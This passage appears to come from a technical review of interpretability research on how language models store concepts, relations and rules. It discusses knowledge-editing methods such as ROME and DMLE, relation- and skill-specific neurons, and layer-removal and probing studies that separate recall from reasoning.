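In LLaMA, ROME changed about a third of the membership judgments. Its instance score was lower in the other models, at 23.0% in GPT-2 XL, 14.2% in GPT-J and 10.6% in Mistral 7B. Wang and colleagues count a high score as a success, because the old instances no longer fit the new definition. But they also say the effect may distort what the model knows about instances, and elsewhere they call it very limited.

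The fine-tuning result is the most informative about location. The model's definitions changed while its judgments about instances stayed almost the same. The definitions also changed when the fine-tuned model wrote them freely, without the correct preceding words that it is given at each step in the first column. GPT-4 judged 366 of these definitions closer to the new meaning and 71 closer to the old one. So the model doesn't seem to use one stored definition both to define a publisher and to recognise one. This doesn't prove that the two abilities have separate locations, because fine-tuning may have changed only the response to prompts that ask for a definition.

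ROME's larger effect on instances is weak evidence for a shared location. The membership question contains the word "publisher", and ROME changes a layer's output at that word. The answer can therefore change even if the edit leaves the model's knowledge of Victoria University Press intact. A better test would have the model complete "Victoria University Press is a", which doesn't name the concept. Another useful test would check whether jockeys become military persons after the edit. If they don't, the edit may have damaged the old meaning of the word without giving it a new one.

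The last row of the table also shows that the model rarely changed its judgments about instances even when the new definition was in the prompt. This makes a low score harder to interpret, because an edit that doesn't change those judgments may still have reached the place where the model keeps the concept.

Wang and colleagues ran causal tracing on two concepts, "publisher" and "school". When they added noise to the name of an instance, the pattern resembled the one for other facts. When they added noise to the concept in a definition prompt, early attention also mattered. They suggest that concepts may depend more on early attention than instances do. However, the difference may come from the prompts, since one required a category and the other a whole definition.

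### Neurons for concepts and relations

Many output vectors favour groups of related words, which is a reason to look for concepts in single neurons. However, *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a concept may be spread over several output vectors. Most searches therefore select a large set of neurons.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for neurons that respond to a relation, such as "is the CEO of", whatever the subject. They used 12 relations and two Llama 2 models. For each neuron, they measured how well its average activity on a prompt separated one relation from the others, and kept the 3,000 best neurons. Most were in the middle layers. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy for most of the relations, including on facts whose subjects were not used in the search, so the neurons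 can't be specific to the facts used to find them.

These units could still be responding partly to wording, because each relation's prompts came from templates. Liu and colleagues found that some of the units also worked in other languages, so wording is less likely to be the whole explanation. Relations also shared units. The sets for "mother" and "father" had 2,053 of their 3,000 units in common, though these two relations also shared many subjects. Disabling the units for one relation sometimes improved answers about another.

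About 16% of the 835,584 units searched in the 7-billion-parameter model are coordinates of the summed output m, not neurons. The rest are the two inputs to each gated neuron, so the search counts every neuron twice. The result shows that a limited set of feed-forward values matters for a relation, but the 3,000 units in that set are not 3,000 neurons.

Other searches have measured how selectively neurons respond without showing that the model needs them. For each of several personality traits, *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) selected the 1,000 units in Llama 3 that responded most selectively. These units were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, but those for agreeableness were also common in the earliest layers. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) proposes that a model first develops separate neurons for "house", "casa" and "Haus", which later merge into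 shared neurons for the concept of a dwelling. To study this, it scores how well each feed-forward neuron detects a concept in each language and correlates the scores between languages. None of these searches found a single selective neuron like those Yona and colleagues found for particular people and places in Qwen2.5-7B, but they were looking for large sets.

### One rule in three forms

A rule can be written as a formula, described in words or applied to numbers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 rules from mathematics and physics in all three forms. One edit changes the formula for the geometric mean from √(ab) to √(a + b). The description should then mention a sum instead of a product, and the answer for 16 and 9 should change from 12 to 5.

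The researchers used causal tracing to find which layers matter for each form. The effects were strongest at the last token of the rule's name.

| Model | Peak for formulas and descriptions | Peak for numerical instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | layers 2–4 | layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | layers 3–5 | layers 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | layers 7–9 | layers 15–16 |

The difference appears in all four models, although the 1,000 tracing examples per form are only 200 rules repeated five times. A model can't store the geometric mean of every pair of numbers, so it must calculate the answer, unlike the publishers in ConceptEdit, which it has to store individually. The later peak may show where the model begins to use the rule in a calculation, rather than where it stores instances.

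Wang and colleagues used the peaks to design an editing method, DMLE. It applies a MEMIT-style update to the early layers for formulas and descriptions, and a separate update to the middle layers for instances. They scored how consistently the new rule appeared in all three forms ("rule understanding") and how well the model applied it to numbers ("instance portability"). Averaged over the four models, DMLE beat the best competing method by 50.2 percentage points on rule understanding and 13.9 on instance portability.

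Most of the gain in rule understanding has little to do with the choice of layers. DMLE edits all three forms of a rule together, while the competing methods edited each form independently. For two of the models, the researchers also tested versions that edited all three forms in one block of neighbouring layers.

| Edit | Qwen2-7B, rule understanding | Qwen2-7B, instances | LLaMA-3-8B, rule understanding | LLaMA-3-8B, instances |
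|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form independently | 19.6% | 39.9% | 12.4% | 26.6% |
| one block, separate updates | 82.5% | 50.6% | 42.3% | 35.5% |
| one block, joint update | 84.3% | 51.4% | 43.0% | 37.3% |
| early and middle layers (DMLE) | 87.6% | 64.6% | 45.9% | 41.2% |

Updating two groups of layers, rather than one block jointly, added about three points to rule understanding in both models. It helped more with instances, adding 13 points in Qwen2-7B and 4 in LLaMA-3-8B. This is better evidence for using tracing to choose layers than most results on single facts. But the researchers didn't test the reverse arrangement, with instances in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones, so the benefit could come from reducing interference between the two updates rather than from the choice of layers.

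### Neurons for broad skills

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether broad skills use separate neurons. They chose four that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks.

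Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score is the change in its activation between the two problems, multiplied by a gradient. Relevance patching uses the same formula but takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model, while here it comes from the original model. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is about 1,770 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

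In that model, two tasks' sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.4% within an area and 2.6% across areas (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either). For sets of this size, that is roughly 390 shared neurons within an area and 90 across areas, compared with about two for random sets. The areas are fairly distinct but not completely separate, and even two tasks in the same area have mostly different selected neurons.

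The researchers then changed the neurons selected for one task while the model worked on a different task. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on the altered problem, its average activation, or zero. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy fell on other tasks in the same area and, in brackets, on tasks in other areas.

| Area of the selected neurons | Altered-problem value | Average | Zero |
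|---|---|---|---|
| language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

All three methods did more damage within an area than outside it, but the size of the damage varied widely. Values from the altered problem support the wrong answer, so the first column overstates how much the model needs these neurons. The model kept most of its accuracy with averages or zeros instead. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between same-area and other-area damage was not statistically significant across the six models.

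A skill can depend on a small set of neurons even when no single neuron is responsible for it. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.03 to the margin of the right answer on ten problems, whose margins are 0.2, 0.7, 1.2 and so on up to 4.7. Removing any one of these neurons changes none of the answers, but removing all 100 lowers every margin by 3 and makes six of the ten answers wrong.

| What one does | Change in margin | Wrong answers |
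|---|---|---|
| set one neuron to zero | −0.03 | 0 of 10 |
| set 50 neurons to zero | −1.5 | 3 of 10 |
| set all 100 to zero | −3.0 | 6 of 10 |
| make all 100 support the wrong answer equally strongly | −6.0 | 10 of 10 |

As in example A, testing neurons one at a time would find nothing. The last two rows also show why values from an altered problem can do more damage than zeros. In a real model, the neurons may do different jobs, like the neurons with different periods that together identify a sum. Han and colleagues tested sets of neurons, not individual ones, so their results don't show how the neurons divide the work.

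The sets probably reflect processing shared between tasks more than they reflect stored concepts. Judging that a rubber duck floats requires some knowledge of rubber ducks, but the experiment selects neurons on one task and tests them on another, such as whether toffee dissolves in water. Any damage on the second task must come from something the two tasks share, which is unlikely to be knowledge about ducks.

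They could have physical reasoning in common, or something simpler. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same format: two solved examples, then a choice between two labels. Han and colleagues found that similarity between prompts could not fully account for the overlap. They also ran the search on GPT-2 and recovered the division between language and reasoning, but not the separation among the three kinds of reasoning. However, GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer to both problems in a pair, so it may have lacked the ability to choose between labels as well as to reason about objects.

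The test battery has no area for recalling facts. In the task closest to conceptual knowledge, the model must name the category of a list, such as "gems" after "sapphires", and the researchers classed this as a language task. The results therefore don't show whether any neurons are dedicated to knowledge of categories.

### Recall and reasoning in different layers

In the six models, neurons for all four areas were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, and only language neurons were also common in early layers. Removing a whole layer would therefore affect several skills. Even so, two studies from October 2025 concluded that recall depends mainly on earlier layers and reasoning on later ones.

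In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers one at a time. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing an early layer lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense continuations, by up to 30 percentage points, while removing a later one made little difference. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing certain middle or late layers of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by more than 50 points.

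These tests also used different scoring methods. On HellaSwag, the researchers compared the probabilities of given answers, whereas on GSM8K the model had to write out a solution. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only the earliest layers seemed important when the researchers compared probabilities, but middle and late layers also mattered when the model wrote its answer. The questions were the same, so a difference between knowledge and reasoning can't explain this.

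Long answers give a damaged model more chances to go wrong. If removing a layer leaves each token with a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a 100-token solution has a 37% chance of containing no error. The division by depth also varied between models. When LLaMA-3.1-8B reasoned step by step on GSM8K, the early and middle layers were more sensitive than the late ones.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, compared 30 recall prompts with 30 reasoning prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then disabled layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active on one type of prompt than the other.

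| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| recall components | −15% | −2% |
| reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| random components | −2% | −2% |

The pattern is selective, but there are only 30 prompts of each type, so a 15% fall is four or five answers. The prompt types also differ in more than whether they require reasoning. The model has to recall a fact to answer "What is the capital of France?", but one reasoning prompt includes the fact that France is in Europe before the question of which continent Paris is in, so the model can copy the answer.

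The study's evidence about depth is also mixed. Fartale and colleagues describe layers 0 to 6 as mainly for recall and layers 17 to 27 as mainly for reasoning. But when they repeated the analysis on different parts of the data, only layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently favoured reasoning. The layers that favoured recall included most of layers 3 to 15, as well as 17, 19 and 25.

A larger study from November, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives further reason for caution. The researchers recorded the activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 24 benchmarks without intervening, and measured what share of the residual stream's coordinates were close to zero at the last token of the prompt. In the lowest layers, this share varied between benchmarks, but it did not differ significantly between those that mainly required knowledge and those that mainly required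 reasoning. Much of the variation came from how the prompts ended. When the researchers added "Answer:" to every prompt, the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably.

Probes trained to read the correct option before the model answered showed a clearer contrast between knowledge and reasoning. On two knowledge benchmarks, the probes improved through the middle and late layers in three models. On two reasoning benchmarks, the probes for Llama and OLMo performed about as well as always guessing the most common option, while those for Qwen did somewhat better. The contrast remained when the researchers swapped the prompt templates. One likely reason is that a model can often retrieve the answer to a knowledge question before it starts writing, but has to work out the answer to a reasoning problem as it writes.

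Early layers can be necessary for knowledge tasks even though probe accuracy on those tasks rises late. If these tasks work like recall of single facts, a removal test detects the early enrichment of the subject, while a probe at the last token detects the answer that attention later extracts. Both tests compare whole classes of task, so neither identifies which weights hold a particular fact or concept. Removing an early layer can also damage the basic word processing that every task requires.
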